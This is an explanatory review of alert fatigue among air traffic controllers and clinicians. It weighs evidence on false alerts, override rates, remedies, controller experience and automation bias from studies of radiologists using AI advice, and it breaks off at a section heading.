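Operators may learn to expect false alerts, keeping a rough estimate of how often alerts are true and responding accordingly. If so, their response should depend on precision, the share of alerts that are true, rather than on the number of alerts. They would respond the same way to ten alerts a day as to 100 if 28% were true in both cases. However, their estimate may be too low, because a controller who prevents a conflict never sees that the alert was true.

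Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that repeats unchanged. It should occur even if every alert is true. People should respond strongly to a new alert at first and less strongly as the weeks pass, and changing its sound or colour should restore the response for a while. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) call habituation desensitisation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

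Operators may also have too little time to check. If each check takes 15 seconds, four alerts in a minute leave no time for anything else. Response rates should then fall when alerts arrive close together and recover as soon as they become less frequent. This counts as alert fatigue only if earlier alerts, rather than an emergency, used up the time. An emergency causes momentary overload instead.

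The mechanisms make different predictions about what would restore the response:

| Change | Learned expectation | Habituation | Too little time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the alerts are true, but their number and appearance stay the same | Gradual recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| The alert gets a new sound and colour | No lasting recovery | Recovery for a while | No recovery |
| Traffic and alerts thin out for an hour | No recovery | Perhaps a little | Immediate recovery |

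Ordinary improvements seldom distinguish the three mechanisms. Removing half of the false alerts, for example, raises precision, reduces repetition and frees time, so all three predict a better response. Records of repeated alerts are also ambiguous. Ancker and colleagues counted how often a clinician got the same alert for the same patient within a year, and used this as a sign of overload because such repeats are usually uninformative and take effort to dismiss. But a clinician who had learned that repeats are useless would ignore them too. More than one mechanism may affect the same person.

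### Whether ignoring alerts is rational

Ignoring unreliable alerts can be sensible. Wiczorek and Manzey point out that it leaves more time for other tasks. In their experiment, people ran a simulated chemical plant and could not check whether an alarm was true. They gained two points for a correct response to an alarm and lost two for a wrong one. If an alarm is true with probability p, acting on it earns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 points on average, and ignoring it earns 2 − 4p. Ignoring alarms therefore earns more points whenever fewer than half of them are true, even before counting the time saved.

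The argument is weaker for controllers, because they can check an alert and because missing a conflict is far worse than checking a false alert. At ten seconds each, checking 69 alerts a day takes less than 12 minutes, spread over everyone on duty. If about four of those alerts reveal a conflict that a controller had overlooked, controllers spend about three minutes checking alerts for each such conflict they find. That is worthwhile unless they badly need those seconds for other tasks.

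A controller might instead ignore only the alerts she is sure she already understands, for example because she has just turned one of the aircraft. Each decision looks reasonable, but if controllers ignored half of the 69 alerts this way and were right 99% of the time, they would ignore about 125 alerts a year for conflicts that nobody had noticed. Conklin and colleagues similarly call learned disregard of security alerts rational given the history of false alarms but "catastrophic when the rare true positive arrives".

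A controller's confidence is also least reliable when she most needs the alert. EUROCONTROL explains that people tend to seek information that fits what they already believe and to reject what does not. If a controller has missed a conflict, the same mistake may keep her from recognising the reason for the alert. The alert is useful because it is independent of her picture of the traffic, and she loses that benefit if she uses the picture to decide which alerts to check.

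EUROCONTROL's guidelines require controllers to assess the situation without delay whenever an alert concerns a flight under their control, and Allendoerfer and colleagues quote a similar FAA rule. These rules do not make alerts more informative, so the guidelines also require air traffic services to keep nuisance alerts to an "effective minimum". They give no figure for this minimum, which they say depends on human factors and local circumstances.

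## Whether false and excessive alerts reduce operators' response

The usual argument about alert fatigue is that frequent false alerts make operators respond less to alerts in general, which causes them to miss true events. There is little doubt that false alerts are frequent in air traffic control, where most conflict alerts give controllers no useful information. It is harder to confirm that controllers respond less or miss true events as a result, and a field study designed to test for both effects found no evidence of either.

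### A search for the cry-wolf effect at five facilities

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar recordings of 497 conflict alerts from five US facilities. They used the aircraft's tracks to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft lost separation. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. The study did not find more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation at the facilities with the largest share of false alerts, as would be expected if false alerts made controllers less responsive.

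Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert. A controller who watches the traffic and turns an aircraft before the system detects a conflict loses little by distrusting the system. The researchers consider this anticipation desirable, and it may explain why the false alerts did no visible harm.

It also means that many of the true alerts concerned conflicts the controller already knew about. Her response to those is poor evidence of how she would respond to an alert about a conflict she had overlooked. Alerts matter most in such cases, which are rare.

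The sample was also too small to rule out a dangerous decline in controllers' response. About 263 of the alerts were true, or roughly 53 per facility. If controllers failed to answer 1% of true alerts at one facility and 5% at another, the expected difference would be about two alerts, which could easily be chance. With each facility counted as one data point, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. In the first section's example, the same rise from 1% to 5% almost tripled the share of conflicts that got past both the system and the controller.

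Radar tracks don't show everything controllers do, because a controller may warn a pilot about another aircraft without changing either aircraft's path. In the voice recordings that Allendoerfer and colleagues analysed for the FAA, 91% of the aircraft that got any response to a conflict got a warning or advisory of this kind, and only about a third got an instruction. Radar data alone would therefore miss many of these responses.

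The result is therefore good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect, in which controllers at the worst facilities ignore true alerts wholesale, but a small effect could have gone undetected.

### Slow and missing responses in the FAA's data

FAA managers asked for the analysis by Allendoerfer and colleagues after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers checked 1,573 conflict alerts against the FAA's database of operational errors and found that none had led to an error. This is only moderately reassuring, because a true rate of about one error in 500 alerts could still produce none in 1,573. At that rate, a facility with 100 alerts a day would have an error about every five days.

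Some of the other figures can be mistaken for signs of alert fatigue, such as the 62% of conflict alerts between airports that got no response. When a controller's first response came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for an advisory and 88 seconds for an instruction.

But there are other explanations for most of this. About 31% of the alerts between airports lasted no more than 12 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognise a problem, agree on a manoeuvre and carry it out, so these alerts ended before any response could have taken effect. Just over half of the aircraft involved were on military, training or other flights with special arrangements, for which controllers were often right not to respond. The researchers suspect that controllers delayed because they were waiting to see how the situation developed.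 In the three cases where a controller's first response was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict, the median delay was four seconds.

Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nuisance alerts desensitise controllers. They base this on research in other fields and acknowledge that their own data do not show how the alerts affected performance.

Their method could hardly have detected alert fatigue anyway, because it counted an alert as a nuisance if the controller did not respond and no operational error followed. If a fatigued controller ignored a true alert and one of the pilots happened to turn in time, that alert would also be counted as a nuisance.

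The same rule affects their widely cited estimate that up to 87% of conflict alerts between airports are unnecessary. The estimate appears to add the 62% of alerts that got no response to those that controllers had anticipated, which were 67% of the remaining 38%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives a lower estimate of 62%, which matches the unanswered alerts alone.

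### What controllers report

Incident reports can show individual cases that are lost in averages. In *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control Phase 2*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) analysed 370 reports containing the word "alarm", "alert" or "warning" that controllers had sent to a confidential US reporting system between 2015 and 2020.

One of the reports comes close to the full three-step argument. A controller had an aircraft at 6,000 feet when the system flashed a low-altitude warning. The same warning often appeared for aircraft at safe altitudes in other parts of that airspace, so the controller assumed this one was also false, but the minimum altitude on the route was 6,400 feet. The controller wrote that erroneous warnings "desensitize us to those alerts" and that fixing them would lead to faster responses.

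However, the controller had also misremembered the minimum altitude as 6,000 feet, which was a second cause. A controller who remembered it correctly would probably have acted even without trusting the warning. The false warnings did harm by reducing trust, because a controller who trusted the warning would probably have discovered this ordinary mistake.

Another controller blamed the many meaningless warnings on awkwardly shaped minimum-altitude areas and admitted to "some complacency" about the warnings. These two accounts show that the effect can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many true alerts controllers answered without filing a report. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody independently verifies the reports. A controller who never noticed an alert might not mention it, and the word search would then have missed her report.

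Many of the reports describe alerts that worked. Ruskin and colleagues coded 194 cases for conflict alerts and judged that the controller had missed the problem in 88 of them. This category includes controllers who recognised the problem only after the alert, and who were evidently still paying attention to alerts.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li had three experienced controllers review all 315 conflict alerts that the system at a West African control centre gave from January to November 2023. Only two were valid, so 99.4% were false. In 258 cases, the system failed to match an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast, drew two tracks for it, and warned of a conflict involving the duplicate. The other 55 false alerts each concerned two real aircraft that were adequately separated.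 Diack and colleagues attribute these to controllers who deleted a flight's record just before it left their airspace.

They also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts made them less aware of the traffic situation. Seven said they usually simply inhibited a false alert, while 19 said they usually analysed it before acknowledging it.

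If these answers are accurate, most controllers kept checking an alert that was almost never right. But controllers may not act as they report, and with only 26 answers, the true share who inhibit alerts could be anywhere from 14% to 46%. Diack and colleagues did not record response times, and two true alerts in 11 months would have been far too few anyway to show whether controllers had become slower to respond.

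The survey suggests that people can dismiss alerts without being overloaded by them. The controllers who inhibited alerts said they did so because of the high number, but the whole centre had 315 in 11 months, or about one a day. They may have been reacting to how few of the alerts were true.

Organisations can also stop responding to alerts by switching them off. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025) collects examples from air traffic services around the world. One European approach unit turned off its conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the separation distances used there. A South American service used the same alarm, which sounded like a ringing telephone, for every kind of problem. It rang all day, so the service silenced it and kept only the visual alerts.

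Individuals have done the same with simpler tools. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation that found someone had muffled a low-altitude alarm with paper and masking tape. Ruskin and colleagues interviewed three former controllers, one of whom said people covered alarms because they couldn't hear pilots over the noise. That problem came from the alarms' volume and could have occurred even if every alarm had been true.

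Switching an alert off affects safety more clearly than a loss of trust does, because the system can no longer warn the controller about a conflict they have overlooked.

### Experiments that vary the reliability of alerts

Facilities with more false alerts may also differ in other ways, such as having heavier traffic. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to more or less reliable systems.

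Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. They had to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick and press a key if a gauge's reading left a permitted range. The range changed every 30 seconds and took some mental arithmetic to apply. The gauge failed, meaning it left its range, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help. The other groups had a voice alert that was always right, gave 32 false alerts, or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

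The researchers measured how well people told failures from normal readings by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z is the same conversion as in the last section's formula for c. A higher d′ is better.

| Voice alert | True alerts answered | False alerts followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Always right | 96% | – | 3.20 |
| 32 false alerts | 93% | 35% | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 100% | – | 2.61 |

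The group with false alerts did worst, and significantly worse than people with no alert. Most of the loss came from following false alerts rather than ignoring true ones. They answered 93% of true alerts, almost as many as the group whose alert was always right. But they also followed 35% of the 32 false alerts and made a few errors in the silent trials, so they reported a failure in about 30% of the normal trials. A hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 30% give a d′ of about 2.0, almost exactly the measured value.

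Even in trials without an alert or a failure, students whose system gave false alerts kept the target in place less well than those with the perfect alert. They were apparently checking the gauge themselves, although their system never missed a failure. This suggests that an unreliable alert may take up more of a controller's attention than it saves, even if she still answers every true alert.

The experiment tested the cry-wolf effect under mild conditions. Even in the group with false alerts, more than half of the alerts were true, and the 80 trials lasted only 40 minutes, whereas controllers may work for years with alerts that are seldom useful. Students who missed a failure lost at most part of a bonus.

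Results from other experiments conflict on whether false alerts do more harm than misses. Dixon and colleagues conclude that they do, but Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft. A setting that gave four false alerts for every miss reduced compliance but improved accuracy and helped people perform a second task. The results may differ because some alerts are harder to check than others. A glance at a traffic display may be enough to check an alert, while the students in Dixon's experiment had to work out whether a gauge was within its range. Ruskin and colleagues also cite Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), who found that both kinds of error worsened air traffic controllers' performance.

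Distrust of one alert may spread to others. Ruskin and colleagues summarise a series of experiments in which people used up to eight automated aids. When one aid made errors, people quickly lost trust in the others too, even though those were always right. A controller who is tired of bad low-altitude warnings might therefore also take conflict alerts less seriously.

Researchers have tried to find the reliability below which an alert does more harm than good. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite 70%, and Ruskin and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis in which Rein and others put it at 67%. Because more than 80% of the conflict alerts in the FAA's data were nuisances, Allendoerfer and colleagues doubt that the alerts improve safety much.

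That comparison may confuse two different measures. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, reliability is the share of all trials, including those without an alert, in which the system is right. In the last section's example, a system that examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft is right about 99.5% of them, although only 28% of its alerts are true. Its reliability is therefore far above the 70% limit, even though the share of its alerts that are true is far below 70%. Rein and colleagues cautioned that they could not set one limit for every field.

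A simulation with working controllers gives another reason to doubt the limit. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), eight controllers handled busy traffic with a conflict probe, a tool that predicts conflicts several minutes ahead. Technical faults made the probe less reliable than planned in many runs. Controllers still used it when it appeared on their main radar display, and it improved their performance, but they complained that the excess of yellow alerts was distracting. An unreliable alert can evidently help people even while it annoys them, though a study of eight controllers is too small to show how unreliable it can become before it stops helping.

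### Workload and repetition in hospitals

Hospitals and clinics log millions of alerts and how clinicians responded to them, so researchers can compare the possible causes of fatigue using far more data than air traffic studies can collect. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccination) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

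The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher.

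The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference to their acceptance of reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over the following months, although a decline would be expected if people simply get used to an alert. These results fit best with clinicians learning that certain reminders are not worth reading.

This evidence is not conclusive. Yearly visits are a crude measure of time pressure, because a part-time doctor can have few visits and still be rushed in every one. Six reminders are also a small sample. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In their own study, clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which does not fit the idea of overload.

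Repeated reminders could be a result of low acceptance as well as a cause of it. If a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue vaccination, the patient remains unvaccinated, and the reminder will probably return at the next visit. To find out whether repetition itself lowers acceptance, a clinic would have to suppress repeats for a randomly chosen group of clinicians and see whether they accepted more of the remaining reminders.

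More recent reviews mostly report that alerts are a burden. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers devices that track patients continuously and alert nurses when a reading looks abnormal. Of 48 studies that examined the alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff in some hospitals disabled alarms because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them. These counts do not measure how large the effects were or how many deteriorating patients nurses missed.

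*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who got fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may have had sicker patients or busier wards, and the review warns against inferring a cause.

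There is still little direct evidence on how operators respond to alerts from learned models, so the case for alert fatigue with these models rests mainly on findings from older alerts.

### Why an override rate does not prove fatigue

The 2026 review of nursing and prescribing includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue. This makes the usual argument from high override rates to alert fatigue circular, because any system whose users dismiss most alerts then has alert fatigue by definition, whatever the users' reasons.

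A hospital that logs only overrides cannot tell whether doctors are accepting the useful alerts. For example, two hypothetical doctors each receive 100 alerts, of which 20 are useful, and each accepts 20. The first reads every alert and accepts all the useful ones. The second accepts 20 at random, of which only about four are useful, and so misses about 16 useful alerts. Both doctors have an override rate of 80%.

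Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49% to 96% in studies of clinical alerts. Nobody can tell whether even 96% is too high without knowing how many of the alerts were useful. In their own data, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings. That rate could hardly fall further, so it would have changed little even if fatigue had become much worse.

Operators sometimes override alerts for reasons unrelated to earlier alerts. In one report collected by Ruskin and colleagues, a runway-monitoring system issued the tower a go-around instruction for a landing aircraft. The controller let it land because the other aircraft had already left the runway. The person who filed the report later discovered that the crew thought they could use their own judgement, although the instruction was mandatory. Training could correct that misunderstanding, but reducing false alerts would not.

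Timing is another cause of dismissed alerts. Doctors told Newton and colleagues that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, so "there's no fatigue involved there". That doctor might have a very high override rate without feeling tired of alerts, but the hospital would still have a safety problem if an overridden alert were true.

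Changes in override rates can also be misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 alerts are useless and doctors override all of them, along with half of the other 40. The override rate is 80%. If the hospital removes the 60 useless alerts, the rate drops to 50%, even though doctors respond to the other 40 exactly as before. Removing the useless alerts is still worthwhile because it saves time, but the lower rate is not evidence that fatigue has eased. To test that, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same 40 alerts before and after the change.

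### Trials of remedies

Shortening the look-ahead time is the simplest way to reduce false alerts without new data, but it makes some true alerts come too late.

An eight-week FAA simulation tested this trade-off with controllers from several facilities. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* reports that a preliminary field study in 2018 suggested the look-ahead time near airports could be cut from 40 seconds to 35 or 30 without compromising safety. Controllers in the simulation did not know which setting was in use during each run, so their expectations could not influence the comparison. The FAA planned to publish the findings in the first half of 2024, but its announcement describes the test without giving results. If a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to respond, cutting the look-ahead time from 40 seconds to 30 would reduce the time to spare from 20 seconds to ten.

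A system can also wait for confirmation before it gives an alert, as T-TSAFE does. If the system in the FAA's earlier data had waited for one more radar update, the 31% of alerts between airports that ended within 12 seconds would not have appeared, but every other alert would have come 12 seconds later. Ruskin and colleagues cite an experiment by Hansen and others (2021) in which people performed better when low-priority alerts that were likely to be false came after a slight delay. The same researchers found that adding a spoken message to emergency alarms made responses faster.

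Urgency levels are a popular proposal with mixed results. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more noticeable as a conflict gets closer, so that a busy controller can ignore the early stage. But Wickens and Colcombe found that an alert with three levels worked no better than one with two. In the simulation by Willems and colleagues, controllers disliked the yellow alerts, and the researchers expect that a probe with only red alerts would help. Controllers still wanted some information about near-conflicts, so the researchers suggest showing a limited number of them. An extra level seems unlikely to help if it mainly increases the number of alerts.

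US controllers can manually suppress an alert they have already dealt with, but it may not return if the situation gets worse, and supervisors worry that a controller will be blamed if an error follows. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore proposed a snooze function in 2007 that would bring the alert back if, for example, the conflict remained after 20 seconds or the predicted loss of separation went from 75 seconds away to 45. According to IFATCA, two countries in the Americas have a similar arrangement, in which controllers can dismiss an early warning but not the urgent one that follows if their solution fails.

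Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) point out in *Signal Design Handbook* that controllers in the United States still have no way to tell the system that they have acted. They set out a method for designing better alerts together with controllers, and tested it by asking controllers to evaluate the existing conflict alert and help design a new wind-shear alarm. The test shows that the method captures what controllers want, which may not be what makes them respond faster.

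In hospitals, developers are also trying machine learning that suppresses alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. The 2026 review of nursing and prescribing reports that both these systems and alerts with urgency levels have proved feasible only at single sites. A model trained on a tired doctor's overrides could learn to hide useful alerts that the doctor has been dismissing.

All these remedies are hard to test because true alerts are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of unanswered true alerts from 5% to 1%, a trial would need about 280 true alerts with each design, old and new. The West African centre had two true alerts in 11 months, so collecting the first 280 there would take well over a century. A simulator can produce that many in weeks, but only by making conflicts much more common than in real traffic, which would itself give controllers a reason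 to take alerts more seriously.

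## What controller experience protects against and what it does not

Even with well-designed alerts, a controller has to judge whether each alert is plausible and find any conflicts the system misses. Experience should help with both. Gaube and colleagues list "experience of controllers" among the risks but don't say what kind of experience they mean. There are at least five kinds, and a controller can have a lot of one and little of another.

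| Kind of experience | What it should help with | Someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the job | Handling situations that arise only every few years | A newly certified controller who knows her sector and its software well |
| Familiarity with the sector | Knowing where aircraft there normally turn, climb and descend | A 20-year veteran who moved from another facility last month |
| Recent practice | Working quickly and with current procedures | A controller who has just spent six months in an office job |
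| Practice without the tool | Finding conflicts when the tool is silent or switched off | A controller who has used conflict predictions on every shift for ten years |
| Practice with the tool, including its failures | Knowing which outputs to doubt | A veteran on the first day of a new trajectory predictor |

Controllers get less practice with a tool's failures as the tool improves. Suppose a controller deals with 50 conflicts a year. If her alert system misses 5% of them, she will encounter two or three misses a year. If it misses 0.5%, she will encounter one every four years, and the developers may have retrained the model several times in between.

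*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), an experiment with breast X-rays, treated radiologists' experience of the task and their experience of AI tools as separate variables, and for each it distinguished how much experience they had from how recent it was. Experience with one tool can also mislead people about another. A senior radiologist involved in the study warned that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust AI as a result.

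### Experience, training and skill

Experience is what a controller has done, training is what the organisation has taught her, and skill is how well she does the task now. A simulator session can train her for a software failure she has never met at work. Years of work can add little skill if she gets no feedback. For example, if she rejects a correct trajectory prediction and tells the pilot to turn, she never finds out that the prediction was right.

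More experience does not always mean better results, as a Norwegian study of colonoscopy shows. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared seven doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies with six who had done more than 1,000. Before any of them used AI in the study, the less experienced group found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations, and the more experienced group in 28.3%. The less experienced doctors may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps, and the two groups also saw somewhat different patients.

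### How the FAA counts its controllers

According to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028*, the agency had about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026 and another 4,000 people in its training pipeline. About 1,000 of the people in the pipeline were already certified controllers who had moved to another facility and were learning its airspace. In September 2025, these transferred controllers made up 42 of the 118 controllers at Chicago's approach control facility and 36 of the 95 at Miami's tower.

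The share of newcomers will grow. The FAA plans to hire 6,900 trainees over three years. Between 2025 and 2028, it expects the number of new trainees working at its facilities to rise by 36% and the number of certified controllers by only 6%. It is also paying bonuses to keep controllers who could retire, and nearly 400 stayed in the 2025 fiscal year. Controllers also get less practice in a year of service than they used to. They spent an average of 4.01 hours of each eight-hour shift controlling traffic in 2025, down from 4.68 hours in 2008.

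Trainees can work alone at the positions for which they have already qualified, so a simple count of certified controllers understates how many people can handle traffic. The FAA has therefore decided to adopt a measure that counts a trainee as a fraction of a certified controller. The measure comes from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) calculates the fraction from working hours. It takes the average hours that trainees at a given level spend controlling traffic on their own, and divides them by the average for certified controllers at the same facility. These are the figures for the tower at Austin, Texas, in 2024:

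| Group | Full-time staff | Hours controlling traffic, per person | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 32.8 | 1,111 | 1.00 | 32.8 |
| Trainees, level 3 | 0.8 | 724 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Trainees, level 2 | 3.0 | 599 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Trainees, level 1 | 2.6 | 542 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| Trainees, level 0 | 2.7 | 206 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 42.0 | | | 36.8 |

The FAA has set its own weights but doesn't publish them in the plan. It says they reflect the recent practice controllers need to stay qualified and the time trainees need to train.

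The measure is useful for planning shifts, but it describes how much traffic work a team can do, not how safely the team does it. A trainee's weight of 0.54 means that she spends about half as many hours controlling traffic as a certified colleague, not that she is half as likely to notice a bad prediction. A controller who qualified last week counts as much as one who qualified 25 years ago. The lowest level includes both new academy graduates and veterans who have just arrived from elsewhere, although the veterans probably need to learn only the new airspace.

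The weights can rise because a facility is short of experienced people. If Austin had made each of its level 2 trainees control traffic for 900 hours instead of 599, their weight would have risen from 0.54 to 0.81, and the tower would have looked better staffed. The measure also doesn't cover practice with or without particular software, so it can't be used as it stands to rate inexperience.

### Why experience should help and how it can mislead

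A controller who knows her sector can use that knowledge to judge the software. If arrivals from the north always begin to descend before a certain point, a forecast that keeps one of them at cruising altitude beyond it will look wrong to her at once, though a newcomer might accept it.

Experience also provides a fallback if the system is switched off. In the first section's example, the controller overlooks 20% of conflicts when no alert sounds, and just under 2% of all conflicts get past both her and the system. If a more experienced controller overlooks only 10% without an alert, about 1.5% get past both, which is a modest gain. With the system off, however, the added experience reduces the share of missed conflicts from 20% to 10%.

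Long experience may not always help, for three main reasons. A controller's sense of what is normal comes from past traffic and can go out of date. After an airspace redesign, a veteran might reject a correct forecast because aircraft never used to turn there, while a newcomer would have no such habit to unlearn. A controller who has seen years of correct outputs can also come to believe that checking them is a waste of time. And if the software has been finding conflicts for her, she may have become worse at finding them herself.

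### Whether experienced people resist wrong advice

The clearest comparisons come from radiology, where researchers can show the same images and the same wrong advice to people with different amounts of experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of images that each group sorted correctly:

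| Radiologists | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists did about equally well when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. Moderate experience made little difference. The comparison is between correct and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made without advice.

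A smaller study does include readings without AI, and it found stronger protection from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

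With 30 readings per group, the experts' apparent immunity could be partly due to chance. The AI's advice may also have been easier to check. A mark on a scan points to one blood vessel, which an expert can examine and dismiss, whereas a suggested category is a judgement about the whole image. Controllers get both kinds of advice. A conflict alert identifies two aircraft, while a traffic forecast for the next three hours gives them hardly anything to check on their screens.

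Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. This seems to conflict with the results above. They had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions, and measured each estimate's error as its distance from the reference probability. AI reduced some radiologists' average error by up to 1.4 percentage points and increased others' by up to 1.3.

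The results are compatible, because Yu and colleagues measured the average benefit over all cases, and most of the AI's predictions were good. Predictions within 20 points of the reference reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points, while predictions that were off by more than 80 points increased it by almost 17. But only 371 readings involved AI errors that large, compared with about 176,000 that involved accurate predictions. Such an average can hide a big difference in how people handle bad advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists did 26 points better than inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. If only 5% of the advice had been wrong, the gap in overall accuracy would have been less than four points (80.5% against 76.7%).

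Yu and colleagues also identified a statistical artifact that makes weaker readers seem to gain the most from AI. The benefit is a radiologist's error without AI minus her error with it. If she has bad luck on the cases she reads alone, her error without AI looks high, and so does her benefit. When the researchers calculated both from the same cases, each extra point of error without AI was associated with about 0.36 points more benefit, but they found no reliable relationship when they used separate cases. Similarly, an air traffic service that gave a new tool to its weakest controllers after a bad month could credit the tool with an improvement that would probably have happened anyway.

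Skill predicted how well people performed with AI, but not how much they gained from it. The radiologists who were more accurate alone were generally still more accurate with AI. A meta-analysis of fracture diagnosis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, also suggests that AI did not make up for a lack of experience. Junior doctors using AI performed worse than senior doctors using it, though the difference was statistically significant only after the analysis allowed for the type of scan.

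A person who recognises the right answer may still not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists classified breast images and then chose what to do for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, trainees who had classified the image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Trainees combined a wrong classification with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A junior controller might see that a recommended route makes no sense and accept it anyway because she doesn't want to be the one who overruled the software. More knowledge of the traffic would not help her much, but a supervisor who backs controllers when they reject an output might.

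### Complacency in experts

An experienced controller can recognise a conflict only if she looks at the two aircraft involved. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on people who check automated systems too little and concluded that complacency affects both experts and beginners, occurs mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and cannot be overcome by simple practice. On this account, a busy controller looks where she expects to be needed, so she has good reason not to watch what a usually reliable system is already monitoring.

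*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced, certified controllers in simulated traffic. An aid that pointed out conflicts improved their performance when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without the aid than with it. The experiment shows that an imperfect aid can impair even experienced controllers, but it can't show whether new ones would have done worse.

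Eye-tracking in radiology supports the attention explanation. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that readers detected a median of 71% of cancers normally and 39% when the AI had failed to mark the cancer. They looked at the images less often and for less time in those cases.

A controller can also fail to detect a warning after looking at it. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) tracked the eyes of 26 students in a simplified air traffic simulator and distinguished three ways of missing a warning. Some students never looked at it. Some looked but did not report it, which the researchers took to mean that it had not registered. Others reported it but misjudged what it meant. The paper recommends better displays for the first problem, a lighter mental load for the second and more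 training for the third. If that is right, experience should mainly reduce misjudgements, and relying on experienced controllers to notice a badly placed warning would be the wrong remedy. The students had no experience as controllers, so the experiment could not test whether experience has this effect.

### Skill lost through disuse

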